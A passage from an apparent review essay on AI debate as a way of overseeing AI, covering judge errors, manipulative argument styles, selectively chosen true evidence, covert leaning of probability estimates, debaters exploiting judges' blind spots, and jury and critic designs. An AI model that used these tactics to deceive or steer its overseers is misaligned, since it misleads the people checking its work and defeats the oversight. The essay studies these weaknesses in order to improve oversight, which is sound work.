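| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |
| Judge missed a clear point | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge stopped too early | 8 | 25 | – | – |

In consultancy, judges mostly went wrong because they never saw the evidence against the consultant's answer. A consultant defending a wrong answer would quote passages that seemed to support it and avoid the ones that refuted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge then cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding evidence or none exists.

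In debate, an opponent has the knowledge and motive to supply the missing passage, and most wrong verdicts came when it failed to. Often the story contained a sentence that settled the question, but the honest debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. Both teams conclude from this that debate will improve as debaters do. They may be right, but their method could not easily have produced evidence against it, because they examined only the wrong verdicts, where the honest debater's missed chances are easy to see. A more skilled dishonest debater might have overturned some of the correct verdicts, and Michael and colleagues concede that such missed opportunities are hard to identify.

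Some errors would also remain even if the debaters were better. In 26% of the mistaken verdicts on Khan and colleagues' debates, the right answer was hard to support with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or guess that went beyond the text. Other errors look easy to prevent. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had just convinced her. Requiring the judge to wait one more round would remove that problem and add little time.

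### Judges who begin with a view

In 97% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first probability estimate lay between 35% and 65%, because judges had no prior opinions about a story they had not read. Overseers outside the laboratory often have prior opinions, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people with firm beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. On COVID-19 claims, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

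The gains were smaller for climate claims and among people sceptical of the mainstream view, the group that most needed correcting. Confirmation bias may be one reason. People who already held the mainstream view would find the true side's arguments more agreeable and might accept them without examining them closely. If so, some of the improvement came from people hearing their own side argued well.

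In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects on which most people have only weak beliefs, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They asked participants for their general view of a subject and arranged for roughly half to start with a false one, for example that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant then chose between two more specific statements, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

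There was no hidden text, and participants could not use outside sources. One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. The first debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a country cannot ban something that does not exist.

The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of people.

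| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Began wrong and switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Consultancy, which uses a single AI, changed more minds than debate did (34 out of 80, compared with 23 out of 92) and raised confidence more. But it was as likely to move people away from the right answer as towards it. In debate, people who began with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as those who began with the right one.

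The improvement in debate is statistically significant. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. An exact test on those counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.003, and Carro and colleagues report 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

It is less clear that these judges ended up better than chance. They got 53 of 92 answers right, and the 95% confidence interval, about 47% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues report no test of this. The judges started at 41%, so they could have really improved and still be little better than guessing. In other parts of the study, more people read debates and gave their own verdicts before discussing them in a group. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 of them and from 50.5% to 54.3% among another 105. Neither rise was significant after correction, but all three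 groups together gave 190 right verdicts out of 324, or 58.6%. Guessing would rarely produce a score that high (p is about 0.002 if the verdicts are independent). Debate therefore probably does bring such judges above chance, though they would still be wrong about two times in five.

Carro and colleagues also report no test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, because the other result may just be noisier. The final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, are close enough for chance to explain the gap. The changes in accuracy, a gain of 16.3 points for debate and a loss of 2.5 for consultancy, are further apart, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. That value is not corrected for the paper's many other tests, and the debate group had more room to improve.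 The evidence favours debate, but less strongly than the paper's summary suggests.

Accuracy rose most among people with a false general view of the subject, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. Rahman and colleagues found the reverse for sceptics. The difference between the studies is plausible, because few people have a stake in whether mirror-image molecules exist. But neither group's change was significant by itself, and those who began with the false view were still wrong more often than right.

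In a further condition, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group was right 58.4% of the time, which was also not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the similar accuracy of the two debate groups is weak evidence for this, because their accuracy could differ by as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

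The false side may also have had an unusually hard task. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the general view behind its answer, so the AI defending the research-only story had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft do not exist, which anyone who remembers Concorde can reject. Without that requirement, a dishonest debater would concede that Concorde flew and dispute a fact the judge had never heard of.

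Results were mixed when language models replaced human judges. GPT-4 Turbo, judging Khan and colleagues' debates without access to the story, was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, where the models already knew many of the facts, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, had no significant effect on four comparable models, and lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. Debate may therefore help people even where it doesn't help an automated judge.

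### Right verdicts without checking

The two AIs in a debate disagree, so a judge cannot score above chance by agreeing with whatever an AI tells her. If she is right more than half the time, she is showing discernment. But she can do this without checking anything, by responding to some other feature of the exchange that tends to accompany the truth.

How well the AI lies may affect the results. Judges of GPT-4 consultants did better when the consultant was wrong than when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that when judges caught a clumsy lie, they could tell that the AI was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant could not remove a judge's doubts as completely. Khan and colleagues' debaters gave similar help when they conceded. With debaters like these, a judge who picks the more fluent or more consistent one will be right fairly often, but she will lose that advantage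 when a model defends falsehoods as well as it defends the truth.

A lay judge may also rely on the opponent to do the checking. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Their explanation is that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and has not. This inference is reasonable and may often be the best one available to a layperson. But it makes her verdict depend on the opponent's skill, and the table of errors shows how often the opponent missed the decisive passage.

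Some judges also seem to check what they are told. In a survey after one of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments, 13 of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations, and judges tended to go wrong when the side arguing for the truth quoted badly. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges had nothing to consult, so they could compare the arguments only with each other and with their own memory. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check the second debater's argument and could only decide which account sounded better.

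A test modelled on Trouche and colleagues' puzzle about who is looking at whom could show whether judges check a debater's argument against the quotations or go by its manner. It would keep the winning debater's speeches but alter the hidden story so that the quoted passages no longer supported the answer. Only judges who had checked the argument against the quotations should then change their verdicts.

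## How presentation sways the judges of a debate, and whether panels correct it

A judge can follow a debate carefully and still misread the evidence at the end. Suppose the charity's trustee sometimes misreads a figure because she is tired. Neither AI can predict which figure it will be, and a second look will usually correct the mistake. But suppose she takes every amount to be in pounds, and one of the 1,024 receipts is a hotel bill for 15,600 Hong Kong dollars, worth about £1,600. The AI with the inflated total can hide its entire false £14,000 in that bill. At every split it adds the money to the half that contains the bill, and when the trustee finally reads the receipt, she finds the 15,600 that the AI claimed. Reading it again doesn't help, so the second AI can win only by convincing her that the bill isn't in pounds.

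Tiredness causes random error, which varies between occasions and averages out over many of them. If a judge answers a question correctly 70% of the time and her errors are independent, asking her 25 times and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 98% of the time. The mistake about currency is a systematic error, which recurs whenever the same circumstances do. She would make it all 25 times, and a debater that knows the circumstances can create them.

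A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor predictor of how she will do against a debater that knows her weaknesses. The trustee reads 1,023 of the 1,024 receipts correctly, but she can still misjudge every debate that ends at the one she misreads, the Hong Kong bill. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies this kind of error as a weak point of debate. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, also says that debaters can steer towards human judges' cognitive blind spots.

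### Four styles of argument

Liu and colleagues tested whether the style of an argument can produce such errors in people. For each of four detective stories, one AI accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had most suspected. Each gave three speeches, setting out the facts, making its accusation and rebutting the other side. The AIs could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. The judges had not read the stories.

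Each story had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- anchoring, which changed where earlier information reappeared in the argument, to exploit people's tendency to stay close to what they hear first
- fallacies, such as misstating the opponent's case or presenting two possibilities as the only ones
- jargon, meaning technical or legal-sounding language that added no information
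- length, which included one more supporting reason.

The experiment used two versions of every combination of story, style and side, which made 64 manipulated debates out of 68 in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate for $4.50, plus $0.50 if they named the culprit.

The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If A is the side that speaks first, the shift is

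½ × [P(judge picks A, given that A is manipulated) − P(judge picks A, given that B is manipulated)].

Moving a style from one side to the other therefore changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them were well within what chance could produce.

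Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments chosen because they swayed models, and a typical long or jargon-filled argument might have a smaller effect. But training an AI to win debates would select arguments in a similar way, so the choice is realistic for studying that danger. The length condition is harder to interpret, because a judge swayed by an additional reason may be responding to the evidence rather than to the length. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the judges but not about the stories, of which there were only four.

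A more serious limitation is that the experiment reused the other side's speeches from the plain debate unchanged. When one AI committed a fallacy, its opponent's rebuttal still answered the original argument and could not point out the fallacy. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on opponents pointing out such flaws. The experiment shows that style influences people who hear two sides, but not how much it would influence them if the opponent objected to it.

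The plain side also never used a style of its own. Two AIs trained to win would presumably both use whatever works, and the effects might then cancel unless a style helped falsehoods more than truths. Fallacies may well help falsehoods more, since an AI defending the truth has sound arguments available and loses less by avoiding fallacies.

### Who noticed, and who spoke first

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, only 88 (30%) identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or having already rejected that side's argument may have made them more willing to call it biased. Only 33 judges (11%) also named the right style. They too chose the manipulated side less often, at 46%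 compared with 60%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Speaking order appeared to matter more than any style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the first pair. Judges also chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, but the same preference for the opening side, whatever its cause, would produce roughly these figures when combined with the effect of style.

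Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found a bias in the opposite direction, towards the second speaker. They also presented each debate in both orders. Reversing the order for half the judges doesn't remove any judge's bias, but it makes the two halves err in opposite directions, so their errors tend to cancel. This works even if the experimenter doesn't know which position the bias favours.

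Across both orders, the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about things like motive and opportunity. This correlation has at least two explanations. Attention to physical evidence may have led people to the culprit, or the stories in which physical evidence clearly implicated the culprit may have been the easiest both to solve and to explain in those terms.

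### A correct verdict and a false impression

Liu and colleagues measured the harm to verdicts. A debater can also influence what a judge believes about a question she wasn't asked to decide. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The AI arguing that it is unsafe can win with true evidence chosen to hint that neglected maintenance is the cause.

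A search problem in the same paper suggests how to put numbers on this. Suppose the bridge has 40 dangerous defects. The judge knows that one cause, neglected maintenance or poor design, accounts for 30 of them and the other for 10, and she thinks it equally likely to be either way round. In fact only 10 come from neglected maintenance. The AI shows her three defects, all of them real, and all from neglected maintenance. If she assumes that it picked them at random, the probability she should give to maintenance as the main cause is

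(30 × 29 × 28) / (30 × 29 × 28 + 10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.97.

She correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but she becomes almost certain of a false explanation because she treats the evidence the AI selected as a random sample. A random choice would have produced three maintenance defects only about 1% of the time. A judge who knew that the AI would show maintenance defects regardless would learn nothing from them about the cause.

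An opponent will often have no reason to correct the judge's false impression. The other AI is arguing that the bridge is safe, and explaining that most of the dangerous defects come from poor design would hurt its case. The false impression is also not about the question that decides who wins.

Holland and colleagues describe the general situation with two quantities. The task objective, Φ, measures how well the AI does what the debate rewards, such as winning. The latent objective, Ψ, measures some other effect that it wants to have on the judge. The AI maximises

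Φ + λΨ,

where λ is how much it cares about the second effect, while keeping its expected score on Φ above some acceptable level. Whenever many different arguments would win, it can choose among them for their effect on Ψ at little or no cost.

They then prove results about an existing debate protocol for long computations, some steps of which may call for human judgement. At each of *T* steps, the first AI states the probability that the next result will be "yes". The second AI can challenge this figure, in which case the judge samples the step repeatedly and rules against the first AI if the figure is off by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* depends on how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. The first AI makes an honest estimate, then moves it by a small amount Δ, up if the answer to a hidden question is yes and down if it is no.

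If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent will almost never have grounds for a challenge. The first AI's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself ends in "yes". Meanwhile, the information that the debate reveals about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about that question, in bits. Each shift is too small to challenge, but they all lean the same way and so add up.

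The theorem is less relevant to a lay judge than the bridge is. The smallest *d* the protocol allows is 150, so Δ must be below 1 in 2,400, and Δ²*T* does not reach 1 until the debate has run for more than five million steps. The theorem also measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden question, not how far it misleads anyone. In the strategy Holland and colleagues analyse, the shifts follow the true answer, so a judge who could decode them would learn something true. They mention distorting the judge's beliefs as an alternative objective but prove nothing about it. In ordinary debates too, rewarding correct verdicts leaves the AI free to choose among true statements, and prose gives it far more freedom than a probability with a tolerance of 1 in 2,400.

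As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the second AI challenge a persistent lean as well as a single inaccurate figure. Averaging over a window of *W* steps makes shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*) detectable, so a window of 100 steps exposes shifts ten times smaller than a single step does. An AI that leans by at least that much then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one defending a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work, and the check requires a true value to compare each figure with. For the bridge, someone would need to know the proportions among all 40 defects to show that the three were unrepresentative.

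### What a majority vote can correct

Voudouris proposes replacing a debate's single judge with a jury of people, which he calls debate-by-jury. The idea rests on jury theorems, mathematical results about how often a group decides correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that these results assume there is a fact about which decision is correct, so they apply to the number of receipts in a box but not to a matter of taste.

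If each of *n* judges (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. The table gives the result in percent.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
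|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | 85 |
| 51.4 | 53 | 56 |
| 45 | 41 | 31 |

The second row shifts the first by 8.6 points in favour of the false side, the average effect that Liu and colleagues found. The style lowers a single judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, but it lowers the accuracy of the panel of 25 by about 29 points. Voting removes the random part of the judges' errors but leaves their average lean. In the last row, the style has pushed each judge's accuracy slightly below half, so adding judges makes the panel worse. Voudouris describes this effect when he warns that aggregation can amplify a shared bias.

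The calculation also assumes that, apart from the common lean, each judge errs independently. If all 25 make their mistakes on the same debates, the panel is exactly as accurate as one of them. *SLMJury* gives a formula for the cases in between. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels of language models, puts the variance of the share of wrong votes in a panel of *K* judges in proportion to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*,

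where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two judges. With ρ at 0.2, a panel of 25 is about as steady as four independent judges. With ρ at 0.5, it is about as steady as two.

The case for diverse juries follows from this. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A debater facing one judge only has to exploit her particular weakness, but if the judges have different weaknesses, it needs an argument that fools most of them at once, which should be harder to find. However, a debater would look for weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Most people on any panel would probably read 15,600 as pounds if the bill didn't name its currency. A panel also doesn't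 protect against selective evidence, because all its members see the same three defects.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel in their study of scientific and technical subjects. They formed the panels by grouping judges who had already read a debate and given their own verdicts, then took each group's majority verdict. In a weighted version, more confident judges' votes counted for more. The percentages of right answers are below, with approximate figures for the same judges individually.

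| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 47 | 61 |
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Majority and weighted votes both became significantly more accurate after the debate (p = 0.028 for each, after correction). Carro and colleagues describe voting as producing the largest gains of any panel, at nearly 20 points. Most of that gain comes from the debate, because the same judges improved by about 14 points individually. Part of the rest comes from a lower starting point. The judges' accuracy was slightly below half before the debate, so voting made their first answers worse, as in the last row of the earlier table. After the debate, the majority vote was only one or two points more accurate than a single judge, and the weighted vote about four.

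Those small differences are uncertain because the percentages correspond to 72 groups, probably of about three people each, and the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the simple one. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority of three should have been right about 66% of the time after the debate. The results therefore fit both independent errors and errors that overlap so much that voting adds almost nothing.

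Voting also gives judges no chance to share their reasons. If 30% of people notice which side is using a manipulative style, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a panel of five has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. That person would be outnumbered in a vote but could point the style out to the others in a discussion. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two language models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

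This need not contradict the "truth wins" pattern, which requires members who can recognise a correct solution. Carro and colleagues' groups had no source to consult, so a member who was right about supersonic aircraft had nothing to show the others. Groups might gain more from talking if the debate contained verified quotations, or a fallacy that someone could point to on the page.

### Panels of language models

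Carro and colleagues also ran discussions among language models, where they controlled each judge's starting belief by instructing it with either a true or a false general view of the subject. When all the judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority. In panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges switched, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

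Being right gave the minority no advantage. The table shows how often minority judges switched, in percent.

| | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven identical judges | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three different judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven different judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Among identical judges, those who were right gave way more often, even though they were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more persuasive in such discussions, which would count against the assumption behind debate. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference was not significant in a comparison that allowed for confidence (p = 0.22). They also suggest that judges with a false view may instead have committed themselves to it more strongly. The instructions told judges to argue from their assigned view but to abandon it for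 good enough reasons, and a model could follow one part of that instruction more closely than the other.

Panels of different models did better than panels of identical ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of seven identical judges from 50.9% to 48.1%. The reversal in the table was clear in panels of seven but not in panels of three. Carro and colleagues also gave the different models different demographic personas, so they cannot tell which kind of variety helped. They did not test voting among different models. Forcing identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and enlarging a panel from three to seven made no reliable difference.

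Other studies have measured how much language-model judges err together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of identical Qwen3 models, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, 25 judges provide barely more information than one. Panels drawn from different model families also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model.

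*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one automated judge, Jev, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of those 82 may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key would also make all the judges look wrong together. Even so, adding a second or third model is evidently a poor way to catch a judge's confident errors.

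These models judged exam-style answers and pieces of writing, and several came from the same few developers, so their correlations are weak evidence about human judges. No comparable figure exists for human judges of AI debates, although the value of a human jury depends on how strongly its members' judgments correlate.

### Choosing whose verdicts count

An overseer can act only on the verdicts that seem most reliable instead of adding judges. Carro and colleagues tried this by selecting verdicts according to the judges' confidence. Their judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when they were at least 75% confident, and 75.0% when they were at least 85% confident. The stricter threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Khan and colleagues' confident judges were right 94% of the time, but they could rely on verified quotations.

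Discarding the other 72% is reasonable if the verdicts are used as a training signal and more questions are available, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer to a particular question. The filter may also fail once debaters adapt to it. Persuasion can raise judges' confidence without making them more accurate, as it did in Carro and colleagues' consultancies, and rewarding a model only for confident approval would encourage this kind of persuasion.

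Weighting judges by skill avoids relying on how sure they feel. If judges err independently, the best weight for one who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge should outvote three of the weaker ones. To set the weights, someone has to test the judges on debates with known answers, much as Goldman's novice checks an expert's track record. Choosing judges whose errors differ is harder still. *SLMJury* points out that assembling the least correlated panel requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that for the questions they need the panel to decide.

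How well someone judges ordinary debates may also be a poor guide to how well she will judge a debater that has studied her. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that would fool a panel. Liu and colleagues' debates come closer to an attack, but each judge decided alone. The researchers assigned about five people to each manipulated debate and have released the responses, so anyone could count how often a majority of five chose the manipulated side. Single judges chose it about 59% of the time. If that rate were the same in every debate and the judges erred independently, majorities would choose it about 66% of the time.

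## Aids that direct the judge to evidence and errors

A verification aid changes the material a judge works from, whereas adding judges or weighting their votes does not. The aid can confirm that a quotation is genuine, point out a possible error or suggest what to look up, but the judge still has to check some things herself.

### What a verified quotation verifies

In Khan and colleagues' debates, an AI could place passages from the hidden story between quotation tags. A program marked each passage as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and as unverified if it did not. Judges were instructed to trust only verified passages.

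When a program marks an AI's quotation as verified, a judge who knows nothing about the subject can tell that the words are in the source. But the mark doesn't show that the words support the AI's claim. Suppose a charity's trustee wants to know whether the director misused funds, and the auditors wrote, "We found no evidence that the director misused charity funds." If an AI quotes only the last five words, the program will still mark them as verified. The mark also doesn't show that a passage is representative. If the auditors described one improper taxi fare and fifty proper flights, an AI could quote the whole paragraph about the taxi and leave out the flights.

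The judge has to work out whether a quoted passage bears on the question, what the surrounding text says and whether other passages point the other way. She can judge only its relevance from the quotation alone. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges had seen roughly 1,000 characters of quotation by the end, less than a twentieth of a typical story. They depended on the opposing debater to quote what the first had left out.

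Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed, though only with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They let the AIs give only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an AI defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding the AIs' arguments must have helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues still gave their human judges both, because people find that easier to read. The result may not carry over to people, who might struggle to see why a passage matters without an explanation. It is still a reason to let a judge read the evidence before the argument about it.

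Language-model judges sometimes believed passages marked as unverified, despite the instruction. The marks also protect least against the most capable debaters. Weaker debaters invented more quotations, while stronger ones used more and longer genuine ones, so a strong debater is more likely to mislead a judge by quoting selectively than by inventing quotations. The word "verified" could make a misleading quotation more convincing, since participants in Si and colleagues' study gave quotations from the source as a reason for believing an explanation. Every human judge in Khan and colleagues' study had the marks, so that study can't show whether this happens.

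The method also needs a text the judge already trusts. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

### Critiques and invented flaws

A judge who receives a critique has to check whether the flaw it describes is real and whether it matters to the verdict. This is usually less work than searching the whole answer, but a critic can report a flaw that doesn't exist.

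The early evidence comes from human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise.

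In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programs. Their critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they could filter out some of its false alarms. However, these reviewers could read code, which a lay overseer can't.

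Counting the flaws that people find also doesn't measure how often they reject right answers. If a critic finds fault with every answer, judges will notice more real flaws but may reject more right answers. To test whether critiques help judges tell right answers from wrong ones, an experiment has to include right answers and let the critic approve them.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an experiment of this kind in which every judge was a language model. The judge saw the full task and the full proposed answer. In open consultancy, the AI that wrote the answer also defended it. In debate, a copy of the same AI acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The tasks were 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples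 of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if it matched the solution exactly.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", the F1 score is

2 × (times the judge gave it correctly) / (times she gave it + times it was the correct verdict),

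and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Judge A, who accepts all 100 answers when 75 are right, scores 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", for an average of 0.43. Judge B scores 0.83 and 0.55, for an average of 0.69, although both are 75% accurate.

The table gives the gain from adding a critic, in hundredths of macro-F1. The false acceptance rates are approximations based on counts in the full paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some of their own checking.

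| Critic and judge | Task | Gain | False acceptance, without and with critic (%) | Judge checked, without and with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70, 47 | 100, 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49, 22 | 88, 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 61, 33 | 99, 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 42, 42 | 82, 31 |
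| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 38, 43 | 67, 53 |

The critic helped in three pairs, mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers, and judges rejected few additional right answers. In the other two pairs, the results rule out a gain of more than about three to five points. Even where the critic helped, judges accepted between 22% and 47% of wrong answers. The critics themselves approved between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, depending on the pair.

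More text in favour of the answer did not have the same effect. Neither Qwen pair's judge did better with two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, than with one, and the smaller judge did worse. The critic's first statement was enough in the three successful pairs, where judges who read only that statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal protected a weak judge, but their critic had learned to win by training against the judge, and it fabricated objections. The critics here had no such training and were free to agree, so a rebuttal had less to correct.

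### Did the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why debate worked for some pairs and failed for others: the critic must classify answers better than the judge, and the judge must check objections instead of summarising them as testimony. Where debate failed, the critics classified answers no better than the judges did alone, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge had checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

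The evidence for the condition about the critic is stronger than the evidence for the one about the judge. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have had the same score as the critic. Copying would also have produced no gain in the other two pairs, because those critics were no better than their judges. The scores are therefore about as consistent with judges deferring to critics as with judges checking them.

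The case for checking rests on a review of the judges' written reasoning by another language model, Claude Opus, and nobody has compared its labels with a human reader's. No pair combined a better critic with a judge that failed to check, so the experiment can't show whether such a judge would have lost the benefit. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they present their explanation as a good account of these results and not as a law.

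It matters which explanation is right because a judge that copies a good critic is only as safe as the critic, while one that checks can also reject a bad objection. The difference can be seen in individual cases, and two of the printed debates show what judging looks like with and without checking.

In one successful case, the task was to build a tree, a structure in which nodes branch out from a root. Each node has a count that includes itself and all the nodes below it, and the counts must add up to a required total, *s*. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, with two nodes attached directly to the root. For *n* nodes, the minimum is 2*n* − 1. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3, which is impossible.

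Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked each as passed in a table, and accepted the program. None of these inputs could have exposed the mistake. With the critic, which argued from the minimum total, the judge derived the minimum itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program. The critic missed the flaw at first, accepting a two-node tree with a total of 2 in its first assessment, although the minimum for two nodes is 3.

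In the failed case, the program printed 4 when its input *n* was 0, but it should have printed 1. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a verification table, and in the row for *n* = 0 it cited a special instruction that the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the critic's objection with 99% confidence. If it had traced the few lines of code, it would have found that both the program's output and the critic's claim about that output were wrong.

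Both tables looked like checks, and someone who read only the judge's reasoning would have had trouble telling them from real checks.

### Objections to right answers

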